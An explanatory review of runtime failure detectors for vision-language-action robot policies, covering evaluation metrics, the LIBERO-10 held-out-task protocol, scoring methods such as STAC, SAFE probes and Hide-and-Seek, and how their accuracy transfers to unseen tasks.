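# How well failure detectors for vision-language-action robot policies perform on tasks they were not trained on

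## What a robot failure detector is and how it is tested on unseen tasks

A robot failure detector is a program that runs alongside a robot's controller and raises an alarm when the current attempt looks likely to fail. The alarm gives the robot time to stop, back up or ask a person for help before, for example, a loose grip makes it drop a dish. Most detectors built before 2025 monitored controllers made for a single job. Since then, researchers have built detectors for vision-language-action models, a much broader kind of controller, and this has changed what a detector must do.

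A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images, readings of the robot's joints and a written instruction such as "close the drawer", and outputs motor commands. It is one kind of robot policy, which is any rule that turns observations into actions. Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots through many different tasks. Because one network can then carry out many instructions, roboticists also call VLAs generalist policies.

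Most VLAs plan a short block of movement at a time, called an action chunk. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that computes 50 consecutive actions in one pass, executes 15 or 25 of them, then takes fresh camera images and computes another 50. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands per second, so the model replans every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. OpenVLA, an older open-source model that appears in many failure-detection studies, has a chunk of one action. A detector typically gives one verdict per chunk. In one set of simulated tests in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the policy executes eight actions per chunk at 20 per second, so the detector gives a new verdict every 0.4 seconds. A rollout is one whole attempt at a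 task, from the start to success or the time limit.

### Why the detector has to work on new tasks

People buy generalist policies to give them instructions that the developers did not foresee, and the policies fail most often on those instructions. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), which set out the problem of detecting VLA failures across many tasks, cites evaluations in which VLA models succeed on 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training data and 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. Ai and colleagues (2026) report higher success rates, often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60 and 80% on tasks, or pairings of a task with a robot, that were not in the training data. The two sets of figures come from different policies and tests, so the difference between them does not measure a trend. Even at the newer rates, policies fail one or two of every five attempts at something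 new.

The older method trains a separate detector for each task, after running the policy on that task until there are enough failures to learn from. This takes a lot of work. For their tests on a physical robot arm, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks, 780 in all. Doing this for every instruction a household robot might receive would be impractical.

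One way around the difficulty is to do without examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, takes this approach with monitors that look for inconsistent behavior and stalled progress on the task. The other way is to train a single detector on successes and failures from many tasks, assuming that a failing policy shows similar signs whatever it is doing. Most work on failure detection for VLAs since 2025 relies on this assumption, and testing a detector on tasks outside its training set shows whether the assumption holds.

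### Scores, alarms and how researchers count them

At each step the detector computes a failure score, a number that is higher when failure is more likely. Depending on the detector, the score comes from the policy's internal activations or from its output actions. The score need not be a probability, as Podolinsky and colleagues point out, and some detectors produce scores well above 1.

The detector raises an alarm at the first step where the score exceeds a threshold, and that step is the detection time. Some detectors change the threshold during the rollout. With a constant threshold, the rollout's highest score determines whether there is an alarm, because a single spike triggers it even if the score falls afterwards.

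In an invented example to illustrate the usual measures, a policy fails four of ten attempts at a task, and the detector's threshold is 0.50.

| Rollout | Outcome | Highest score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | 0.75 | yes, 40% of the way through |
| 2 | failed | 0.65 | yes, 60% of the way through |
| 3 | failed | 0.55 | yes, 80% of the way through |
| 4 | failed | 0.35 | no |
| 5 | succeeded | 0.60 | yes |
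| 6 | succeeded | 0.45 | no |
| 7 | succeeded | 0.40 | no |
| 8 | succeeded | 0.25 | no |
| 9 | succeeded | 0.15 | no |
| 10 | succeeded | 0.10 | no |

The true-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that trigger an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm at any step, here one of six, or about 17%.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, here (75 + 83) / 2 = 79%. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because good policies rarely fail. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their detector on a policy that succeeded in 84.2% of its rollouts. A detector that never raised an alarm would have 84.2% accuracy on that policy but 50% balanced accuracy.

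Unlike these three numbers, ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the threshold lies. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Rollouts 1 and 2 outscore all six successes, rollout 3 outscores five and rollout 4 outscores three, so the failed rollout scores higher in 20 of 24 pairs. This gives an ROC-AUC of 83, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Studies compute the score over different portions of the rollout. Gu and colleagues take the highest score over each task's full allowed length, while Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the first quarter of the rollout for their main comparison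 because an early warning is more useful. The two studies' ROC-AUCs are therefore not directly comparable.

Average detection time measures how early a detector raises the alarm. It is the point of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout, averaged over the failed rollouts, with a missed failure counted as 1. In the example, it is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.7. Whether an alarm came in time to help also depends on the failure onset, the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human would take over. If the mistakes in rollouts 1 to 3 all became apparent halfway through, only the alarm at 0.4 came before the onset, so one in four failures was caught early.

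What an alarm is worth to the person who has to respond to it depends on one more quantity, the policy's own failure rate. Podolinsky and colleagues write this out with Bayes' rule. If the policy fails on a share p of its attempts, the probability that an alarm signals a real failure is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-alarm rate. In the table, where p is 40%, three alarms in four are genuine. Put the same detector on a policy that fails once in ten attempts and the figure drops to one in three. The better the policy, the more its operators care about a low false-alarm rate.

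### The common test

Most published results use LIBERO-10, ten simulated household tasks that are long because each chains several movements, such as putting two moka pots on a stove or shutting a mug in a microwave. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it as the long-horizon part of a collection of 130 tasks with written instructions, for research on robots that learn one task after another. Five of the ten tasks take place in a living room, four in a kitchen and one in a study, according to the task list in *SPA* (2024), a paper on visual representations for robots. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark built on the same tasks, divides the moka-pot task into six stages, from grasping the first pot to letting go of the second, and counts an attempt as a success only if both pots stand on the cooking region with the stove still on.

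Most later studies follow the outline of the test in *SAFE*. The researchers run a policy 50 times on each of the ten tasks and label each of the 500 rollouts as a success or a failure. They pick three tasks at random and set aside all 150 of their rollouts. These three are the unseen, or held-out, tasks, and the other seven are the seen tasks. Of the 350 seen-task rollouts, 60% are used to train the detector. The remaining 40% are used to choose the detector's settings and measure how well it does on seen tasks, and the successful ones among them are also used to set the alarm threshold, a step called calibration. The researchers then freeze the detector and the threshold and run both on the 150 unseen-task rollouts. Because the result depends on which three tasks are set aside, they repeat the test with three different draws and report the average.

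Using the same rollouts to choose settings and to report seen-task performance probably inflates the seen-task figure a little, which would make the drop to unseen tasks look larger than it is. Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this by splitting the seen-task rollouts four ways: 65% for training, 15% for choosing which version of the detector to keep, 10% for calibration and 10% for measuring seen-task performance. Most importantly, the studies agree on keeping unseen tasks out of tuning. Park and colleagues, for instance, tune only on seen tasks and apply the finished detector to the unseen ones without adjustment.

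An "unseen" task is one that the detector was not trained on, though the policy may have been. In the LIBERO-10 experiments, Gu and colleagues used versions of the policies that the original developers had already fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the policies may have been trained on the moka pot task.

The number of held-out tasks varies. On physical robots, Gu and colleagues hold out three of 13 tasks, and Podolinsky and colleagues hold out one of eight. In their largest simulated test, which draws on 218 tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues hold out as many as 59.

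A policy that usually succeeds also leaves few failures to test on. Gu and colleagues measured success rates on LIBERO-10 of 53.7% for OpenVLA and 85.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0. At that rate, π0 failed in 74 of 500 rollouts, which leaves an average of about 22 failures in a set of three unseen tasks. Each failure caught or missed then changes the true-positive rate by more than four points. The problem is worse with newer policies. Podolinsky and colleagues found that theirs failed too rarely on the original tasks, so they ran half of their 500 LIBERO-10 rollouts per policy on a variant in which objects block the main camera's view. Even so, π0.5, the successor to π0, failed only 110 times.

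### Ranking and false alarms can come apart

Suppose the ten rollouts in the table come from seen tasks, and the user wants false alarms on at most 20% of successful rollouts. A threshold of 0.50 meets that target, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The robot then starts an unseen task where every score is 0.20 higher, perhaps because the scene is unfamiliar. The ranking of the rollouts doesn't change, so the ROC-AUC is still 83. But three of the six successes now exceed the threshold, with scores of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60. The false-alarm rate rises to 50%, so a person working beside the robot is interrupted in half of its successful runs. Balanced accuracy falls only from 79% to 75%, because the detector now catches all four failures, which offsets most of the extra false alarms.

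Conversely, a detector can keep its false-alarm rate on target on a new task while flagging failures no more often than successes. This happens if its scores on that task are noise with the same spread as the scores of the successful calibration rollouts.

A test on unseen tasks has to check separately whether the detector's score still ranks failures above successes and whether a threshold chosen on the seen tasks still gives the false-alarm rate that the user asked for.

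## How the detectors turn a policy's signals into a failure score

At every step, a detector can use either the chunk of actions the VLA is about to send to the robot or the internal activations, called features, from which the VLA computed that chunk. The detector reduces one of these to a single number, the failure score, by comparing it with a reference such as the policy's previous plan or a store of earlier rollouts. Whether the score works on a new task depends on whether that comparison still makes sense there.

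### Comparing successive plans

Most policies predict more actions than they execute, so a detector can compare the old plan with the new one. Suppose a policy predicts a chunk of h actions, executes the first k and then predicts another chunk. The last h − k actions of the old chunk and the first h − k of the new one cover the same time steps. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran π0 with chunks of 50 actions and had the robot execute five from each, so successive chunks overlapped for 45 steps.

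Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turn this overlap into a score called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. They reason that a competent policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but should not keep switching between the two. Comparing one old plan with one new plan can't reliably detect this switching, because the policies they monitor choose actions partly at random and may plan to go left once and right the next time when both routes are good. STAC therefore compares whole distributions of plans.

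At each replanning step the policy samples a batch of chunks instead of one. The detector cuts out the overlapping part of every chunk and computes a statistical distance D between the old batch and the new batch. One such distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a similarity that equals 1 for identical plans and falls toward 0 as plans move apart:

D² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

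If both batches hold the same mix of left and right plans, the terms cancel and D is close to zero. If the old plans mostly go left and the new ones mostly go right, the last term shrinks and D grows. The failure score after j replannings is the running total

s = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j,

where D_i compares the plans before and after the i-th replanning. Adding up the distances lets the detector catch an arm that jitters slightly throughout the rollout as well as one that jerks once.

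This formula has no task-specific terms. STAC needs no training or examples of failure, only successful rollouts to set the threshold. An arm that shakes should produce inconsistent plans whether it is over a mug or a book. But the threshold carries over to a new task only if successful rollouts of that task contain about as much disagreement between plans as successful rollouts of the old ones. They may well contain more if the new task has more points where the policy can choose between actions.

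In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that STAC tends to give high scores at the steps where a policy commits to one of several valid options. Their alternative, action-chunk entropy, is computed from one batch of samples at a time. For each future step in the chunk, they sort the sampled values of each action dimension into bins and compute the entropy, which is low when a few bins hold all the samples. They then add up the entropies over the chunk. Plans that split cleanly between left and right have a large variance but fill few bins, so the score stays low, while plans scattered over many bins raise it.

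Sampling a batch at every step slows both methods down. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran STAC with 256 samples per step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, against about 0.04 seconds for their own score, so they left it out of their tests on physical robots. Those were small single-task policies, and VLAs are much larger. In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues cut the batch to ten. Compared with drawing one sample, this took 1.5 times as long per step for π0 and 2.2 times as long for π0-FAST, a variant that writes its actions as a sequence of tokens. They also tried STAC-Single, which compares one old plan with one new plan. It is fast, but it loses the protection against random choices between good routes. Neither version applies to OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time and so has no overlapping chunks to compare.

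A policy can also fail while its predictions stay consistent. It may confidently place an object in the wrong spot, or stand still and keep predicting no movement. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that STAC misses such failures, so their monitor, Sentinel, combines it with a vision-language model that judges from video of the rollout whether the robot is making progress. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which they consider acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response. Missing these failures matters particularly for VLAs. In failed rollouts on LIBERO-10, Ma and colleagues found that π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, with successive chunks that closely resemble one another, and that OpenVLA often freezes.

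### Measuring distance from familiar data

Another family of scores measures how far the current step is from steps the detector has on record, rather than how consistent the plans are. Xu and colleagues built one such detector, FAIL-Detect, for policies trained on a single task. They trained it only on successes, arguing that failures are too varied to collect. For example, one policy for putting a square on a peg let the square slip early or late, set it down tilted, or never picked it up. They compared nine scores, and two stood out.

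The one they designed, logpZO, relies on a flow model, a network that learns to move data points gradually until they look like draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They train it on observations, meaning image features and joint readings, from successful runs. During a rollout the detector sends the current observation O through the network and gets a point Z. Observations like those in the training data land where Gaussian draws usually fall, and unfamiliar ones should land far from the center. The probability density at Z is

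p(Z) = C · exp(−½‖Z‖²),

so the squared length ‖Z‖² serves as the failure score. Computing the probability of O itself would be more direct, but it requires a quantity that is hard to estimate when the observation has many dimensions.

The other score, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful data, and the score is the squared difference between the two outputs,

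s = ‖f_random(A, O) − f_learned(A, O)‖²,

where A is the predicted chunk. The learned network has no reason to match the random one on inputs unlike its training data, so the difference tends to be large there.

For a policy trained on a single task, a step unlike anything in its successful runs is a fair sign of trouble. This is not true of a generalist policy given a new instruction and objects it has never handled, because every step is unfamiliar, even in attempts that succeed. Policies still succeed in a substantial share of such attempts, so a score based only on novelty would flag many good rollouts. Gu and colleagues reject novelty alone as a criterion for this reason.

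The problem occurs even with single-task policies. Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions of two tasks on physical robots, for instance by crumpling the towel that the robot had to fold and laying an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of their scores then flagged nearly every attempt, and sometimes almost every success triggered an alarm. They thought some of these successes were so slow and jerky that they perhaps deserved to count as failures, though an operator who only needs the towel folded would still count them as successes. Moving a simulated camera 10 centimeters did not cause this problem, so a change in the image does not always raise the score.

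There are two ways to distinguish unfamiliar situations from failures. One, used by Römer and colleagues in their detector FIPER, is to require a second kind of evidence. FIPER computes two signals, an RND score on the policy's own encoding of the observations and the action-chunk entropy described above. It sums each over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene therefore raises no alarm if the policy still produces a few clear plans. FIPER needs no failure data, but it needs batches of action samples.

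Gu and colleagues use failure data instead. They store the feature vectors of successful training rollouts in one set and those of failed rollouts in another, and score the current vector e by the difference

s = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures).

They tried several distances d. The k-nearest-neighbor version averages the distance from e to the k closest stored vectors. The Mahalanobis version summarizes each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ and computes

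d(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)),

which discounts directions in which the set already varies a lot. They converted RND and logpZO in the same way, by training one model on successes and another on failures.

The subtraction reduces the effect of a task's novelty on the score. Suppose successful steps on seen tasks lie at a distance of 2 from the stored successes and 6 from the stored failures, while a successful step on a new task lies at 9 from both. A score based on successes alone would rise from 2 to 9, but the difference would rise only from −4 to 0, and a clear failure on a seen task might score +4. This works only if the new task lies about equally far from both sets. If the policy mostly failed on the most similar seen task, the nearest stored vectors are failures, and the new task's successes score too high.

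Storing so many vectors also makes the nearest-neighbor method slow and memory-intensive. In Podolinsky and colleagues' largest simulated test, it needed about 3 gigabytes, and each new step took 369 milliseconds on a CPU, nearly as long as the 400 milliseconds the robot spends on a chunk.

### Training a probe on the policy's features

A distance-based score depends on all the features used to compute it, even irrelevant ones such as those that encode the color of the table. A probe, a small network trained on labeled rollouts, can learn which combinations of features accompany failure and ignore the rest. *SAFE* introduced this approach for VLAs.

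The probe takes one vector per step, but the policy's final layer produces many. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate actions token by token, and each token has its own vector. π0 refines random noise into an action chunk over several passes, and each pass produces a vector for each action in the chunk. Gu and colleagues take these vectors just before the policy converts them into actions and pool them into one vector, e, by keeping the first, keeping the last, averaging them all, or joining the first and last end to end. For π0, they pool over actions and over passes separately. They choose the method that gives the best results on seen tasks.

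From e they compute the score with one of two small networks. SAFE-MLP is a two-layer network g that treats every step alone. A sigmoid function σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running sum

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

The score therefore lies between 0 and t and never falls, so a robot that recovers from a mistake keeps the points it collected. With y = 1 for a failed rollout and y = 0 for a successful one, the training loss adds up over all rollouts

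L_MLP = y · Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y) · Σ_t s_t,

which pushes the score of a failed rollout toward its maximum at every step and the score of a successful one toward zero.

SAFE-LSTM replaces the sum with a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier steps forward. Its output s_t, again passed through a sigmoid, stays between 0 and 1 and can fall as well as rise. The loss is the usual one for yes-or-no classification, binary cross-entropy, summed over rollouts and steps:

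L_LSTM = −Σ_t [y · log s_t + (1 − y) · log(1 − s_t)].

Both probes have only one or two layers, to keep them from memorizing the seen tasks. Both losses give extra weight to whichever outcome is rarer. Training takes less than a minute.

Both losses use one label y for the whole rollout, so every step of a failed attempt counts as failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. This effect is stronger than it looks in SAFE-MLP, because each step's output enters the running score at that step and at every later one. Suppose a failed rollout has four steps, the mistake happens at the third, and the network outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, as an observer would want. The running scores are 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9, and the loss is 0.9 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 2.1 = 6.8. Grouped by step, the same loss is 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1, so the two steps before the mistake account for 6.3 of the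 6.8. The weight on each step's own output therefore shrinks over the rollout, although Park and colleagues describe SAFE-MLP as giving later steps linearly more weight. Only the target t for the running score grows.

Gu and colleagues use a plot of a policy's features to argue that such a probe should work on tasks it was not trained on. They ran π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and plotted its feature vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep near neighbors together. The features of failing rollouts gathered in one region, whatever the task, while those of successful rollouts stayed outside it. In one example, the features of a failing rollout stayed outside this "failure zone" until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it. If failures at seven tasks share a region, a boundary drawn around that region should also catch failures at an eighth.

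Whether this argument applies to other policies depends on what the region represents. Gu and colleagues explain that π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO in one way, with its actions becoming unstable and the arm swinging into odd positions outside the camera's view. Images without the arm may well produce similar features in any task, so the region could reflect one policy's habitual way of failing. OpenVLA, which tends to freeze or shake in place, produced many small clusters of failed steps scattered across the map. The probe still separated OpenVLA's failures from its successes, so a single failure region is not necessary, and a two-dimensional map can hide separations that exist across all the dimensions.

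On the physical robot, however, successful and failed features for π0-FAST were mixed together on the map across 13 tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that these tasks are more diverse and that their failures have no common meaning. They link this to the weak results of every detector they tried there, none of which scored above 64 in ROC-AUC on unseen tasks. The visual evidence for transfer therefore comes from simulated tasks, where it is clearest for a policy with one dominant way of failing.

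### Deciding which steps of a failed rollout count as failure

Three later methods keep the small probe but change what it learns from. Two were designed around the fact that a failed rollout contains a lot of normal behavior before the mistake, and the third around concerns about training on what happens after it. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in a bowl. Labeling the grasp as failure teaches the probe to treat correct grasps as signs of failure.

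Their method, Hide-and-Seek, uses no labels for single steps. It averages the features over short windows, passes them to an LSTM like the one in SAFE, and trains it with two losses that compare scores. The first compares a failed rollout f with a successful rollout g:

L_inter = max(0, m − max_t s_t(f) + max_t s_t(g)).

The loss depends only on the highest score in each rollout. With the margin m at 1, a failed rollout that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7, and the loss reaches zero only when the peaks are 1 and 0. In a failed rollout, a high score at any single step is enough, so the probe no longer has to score the good grasp as a failure. The highest score also determines whether the alarm goes off, so training targets the same quantity used for detection. The formula allows pairs of rollouts from different tasks, which should push the tasks' scores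 toward a common scale.

A lone peak leaves the rest of the rollout unsupervised, so the second loss works within the failed rollout. It takes the step at which the score rises most sharply as a stand-in for the failure onset, and then requires the average score from that step on to exceed the average before it by a margin m′:

L_intra = max(0, m′ − average of s_t from the onset on + average of s_t before the onset).

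The total loss is L_inter + λ · L_intra, where λ sets the balance between the two. This is circular, because the probe's scores determine the estimated onset, which then shapes the scores. Park and colleagues reduce the risk by training with L_inter alone until the estimated onset settles. The order matters, because a detector trained on L_intra alone reached a balanced accuracy of only 58% with OpenVLA and 60% with π0, against 83% and 86% with L_inter alone. Adding L_intra to L_inter raised accuracy by a further two to three points.

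Ma and colleagues choose to pay for some step labels and to make each one count. Their probe, FailureSpot, first trains on targets that cost nothing because they come from the policy's actions. At each step they compute

- c, the average distance between the part of the old chunk that the robot did not execute and the matching part of the new one;
- r, the average size of all actions in the chunk;
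- r′, the average size of the actions that the robot executes.

The method adds each value's moving average to the value, takes a weighted sum of the results, and rescales this sum to between 0 and 1. As in SAFE, the probe takes the policy's features as input, and it learns to predict the rescaled sum.

With positive weights, the target is low for a frozen arm, because its actions are close to zero, yet Ma and colleagues list freezing among the failures that action size should expose. Their ablation fits this explanation. Trained on these targets alone, the probe ranked rollouts much better than chance for π0-FAST, whose failures tend to involve wild swings. But it ranked failed rollouts below successful ones for π0, which repeats its grasps, and OpenVLA, which freezes.

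The human labels correct this. Ma and colleagues use the half-trained probe to find the rollouts where its outputs p are most uncertain, measured by the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) averaged over all steps. Annotators label these rollouts, about 15% of the training set, frame by frame, and the probe is trained again on their labels. In a failed rollout, every step from the first clear deviation onward counts as failure. In a rollout that goes wrong and recovers, only the steps between the deviation and the recovery count as failure. Each label therefore describes the robot's state at that step, not the outcome of the rollout. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would raise an alarm during a mistake that the robot later corrects, and the usual rollout-level count would record it as a false alarm.

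Podolinsky and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about which steps to keep. Their probe, VLA-TuG, reads features from the part of the policy that processes images and text, at a layer before the policy forms its actions. It averages the vectors for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers, and feeds the sequence of these vectors to an LSTM. One output gives the failure score. Two others predict the type of failure and match a short description of what the robot is doing, but neither consistently improved detection. Gemini, a commercial model, labeled the onset of failure in each failed rollout from the videos.

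Because they knew the onset, Podolinsky and colleagues could compare four ways of labeling a failed rollout. All four assign 0 to every step of a successful rollout.

| Labeling scheme | Early steps | Last 2.4 seconds before the onset | Steps after the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory (as in SAFE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Post-onset | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Onset | 0 | 1 | left out |
| Pre-onset (VLA-TuG) | 1 | 1 | left out |

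Podolinsky and colleagues leave out the steps after the onset of failure because a probe can lower its loss a great deal by recognizing scenes where the attempt is plainly lost, such as a mug on the floor and the arm hovering over an empty table. These scenes can also make up much of the data, since failed rollouts run on to the time limit. A probe trained on them learns what an attempt looks like after it has failed. To warn in time, it has to recognize an attempt that is about to fail, which may look different. The late steps are omitted instead of labeled 0 because labeling a visibly failed scene a success would contradict the other labels.

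In tests on LIBERO-X, the benchmark that supplied the 218 tasks, the other three schemes lost on average between 24% and 50% of the early-detection area, which counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the onset. The scheme that labeled only the late steps as failures did worst. On LIBERO-10 the differences were small and mostly within the variation between splits. The measure favors a probe trained to fire early, but operators do need early alarms.

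The result weakens the complaint about mislabeled normal steps. VLA-TuG labels the first seconds of a failed rollout as failure, as SAFE does, and it beat the onset scheme, which labels them as normal. Some of those seconds may not be normal. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures the robot went for the wrong object or control, typically within the first six seconds, and the features may show the wrong target before the arm's motion does. But the first images of a rollout also show the task and scene, so a probe can lower its loss just by learning which tasks and scenes the policy tends to fail.

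## How well the scores separate failures from successes on unseen tasks

### SAFE in simulation

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues compared their two probes, SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM, with 17 other scores in four simulated tests and one on a physical robot. Three of the simulated tests use the common LIBERO-10 test, run with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The fourth uses SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes copy existing real-robot recordings. It has two robots with four tasks each, such as opening a drawer or stacking one cube on another. The policy is an open-source reproduction of π0, with a separate model for each robot. For this test, they ran 100 rollouts per task, held out one task per robot, trained a separate detector for each robot and averaged the two results. They repeated every simulated test with three different draws of unseen tasks.

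The table gives the mean and standard deviation of ROC-AUC on the unseen tasks over the draws. The last column shows the best of the 17 other scores in each test. On LIBERO-10, the researchers cut all rollouts of a task to the same length before scoring them, because failures otherwise stand out by running longer.

| Test | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 ± 5.4 | 72.5 ± 5.6 | 69.5 ± 6.1 (nearest neighbors) |
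| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 80.4 ± 5.7 | 84.5 ± 7.3 | 85.3 ± 6.7 (STAC) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.3 ± 11.9 | 71.1 ± 6.9 | 75.2 ± 5.1 (spread of gripper commands) |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 84.8 ± 8.1 | 80.1 ± 10.5 | 74.7 ± 15.0 (logpZO) |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka arm | 64.2 ± 5.9 | 58.7 ± 4.4 | 60.3 ± 4.8 (nearest neighbors) |

Averaged over the four simulated tests, SAFE-MLP scores 78.0 and SAFE-LSTM 77.0. The next best method, nearest-neighbor difference with cosine distance, averages 73.9. Most of SAFE-MLP's four-point lead over it comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE-MLP scores 13.5 points higher. On the three LIBERO-10 tests, the two methods nearly tie, with averages of 75.7 for SAFE-MLP and 74.8 for nearest neighbors.

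No method is best in every case. STAC, which measures disagreement between successive plans, has the highest score on π0-FAST, 85.3, but scores 47.9 on π0, slightly worse than chance. This fits the policies' behavior, since π0-FAST's wild swings make its plans inconsistent and π0's repeated grasps do not. The best method on π0 samples ten action chunks and measures how much their gripper commands vary. It needs the extra samples but no training.

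The standard deviations are large because the unseen tasks differ greatly from draw to draw. For SAFE-MLP on π0, a standard deviation of 11.9 over three draws means the best and worst draws were at least 20 points apart. A two-point difference between methods in this column is therefore weak evidence of which would do better on another three tasks.

With OpenVLA, the probes do no worse on unseen tasks than on seen ones. SAFE-MLP scores 72.7 on seen tasks and 73.5 on unseen tasks, and SAFE-LSTM scores 70.2 and 72.5. However, the unseen tasks may have been easier to judge. Nine of the other scores involve no training on the seen tasks, because they come straight from the policy's output probabilities or from the spread of its sampled actions, yet all nine are also higher on the unseen tasks, by 3.7 points on average. That rise must come from the tasks themselves or from the smaller number of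 tasks in the unseen pool, since ranking rollouts from three tasks together is easier than ranking rollouts from seven. SAFE-MLP gained only 0.8 points under the same conditions, so it may have lost a little in transfer. Several of the nine scores are close to chance, so this comparison is rough.

Failure detection for π0-FAST is clearly worse on unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP falls from 90.1 on seen tasks to 80.4 on unseen ones, and SAFE-LSTM falls from 93.0 to 84.5. The six distance and novelty scores, all fitted to the seen tasks, fall by 7 to 11 points, while STAC rises by 2.

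On SimplerEnv, where a detector learns from only three tasks, the probes decline much less on unseen tasks than the distance-based scores do. SAFE-MLP falls from 89.5 on seen tasks to 84.8 on unseen ones. The nearest-neighbor score falls from 90.2 to 71.3, and the Mahalanobis score from 88.4 to 52.8 (standard deviation 32 points). This is the study's best evidence that a trained probe can ignore features that distinguish one task from another, but it comes from one held-out task per robot and draw.

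### Thirteen tasks on a physical robot

The test on the Franka arm is the most relevant of the five for using a detector outside a simulator. The policy is a version of π0-FAST that its developers trained on DROID, a large public collection of real-robot recordings, and Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune it further. Their 13 tasks include closing a door, pressing a button, unfolding a cloth and putting a carrot and a ball in a bowl. Each draw holds out three tasks, which gives 90 failures to test on, about four times as many as in an average draw for π0 on LIBERO-10. The researchers also averaged results over five draws instead of three.

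SAFE-MLP scores 86.8 on seen tasks and 64.2 on unseen ones, losing about three fifths of its advantage over guessing.

Every other method does worse on the unseen tasks. The Euclidean nearest-neighbor score falls from 80.4 to 60.3, SAFE-LSTM from 77.3 to 58.7, and the Mahalanobis score from 75.5 to 53.9. Six methods score below 50. STAC-Single, the only version of STAC fast enough for the robot, scores 38.0.

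Some of the drop may again come from the draws, since the five scores that involve no training also fell by 4 to 7 points on the unseen tasks. Those scores were already close to chance on the seen tasks, so their drop is a poor guide to the size of this effect. Even so, subtracting 4 to 7 points from SAFE-MLP's drop would still leave a loss of more than 15 points.

A shortage of training tasks can't easily explain the result either, because the detector was trained on ten tasks here, compared with seven on LIBERO-10 and three on SimplerEnv. If the variety of the tasks is the cause, as Gu and colleagues suggest, the simulated results show how well the detector works when new tasks resemble the old ones. A household robot would probably face tasks more like those in the Franka test.

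### Probes trained to find the failing steps

Two studies from 2026 test whether better training signals improve transfer to unseen tasks. For Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy averaged over target false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25%. Each test uses three draws of unseen tasks.

On LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek performs almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones. Its balanced accuracy is 85.2% on seen tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones with OpenVLA, and 88.5% and 89.2% with π0. SAFE-MLP, trained on the same rollouts, fell from 82.3% to 77.5% with OpenVLA and from 87.0% to 80.1% with π0. Hide-and-Seek's advantage is therefore less than three points on seen tasks and about six to nine on unseen ones. The researchers also tested a detector that was not trained on any of the tasks, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that judged from the camera images whether the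 robot was failing. With OpenVLA, it reached 71.2% over seen and unseen tasks together, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek, and needed 2.3 seconds per step. It is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

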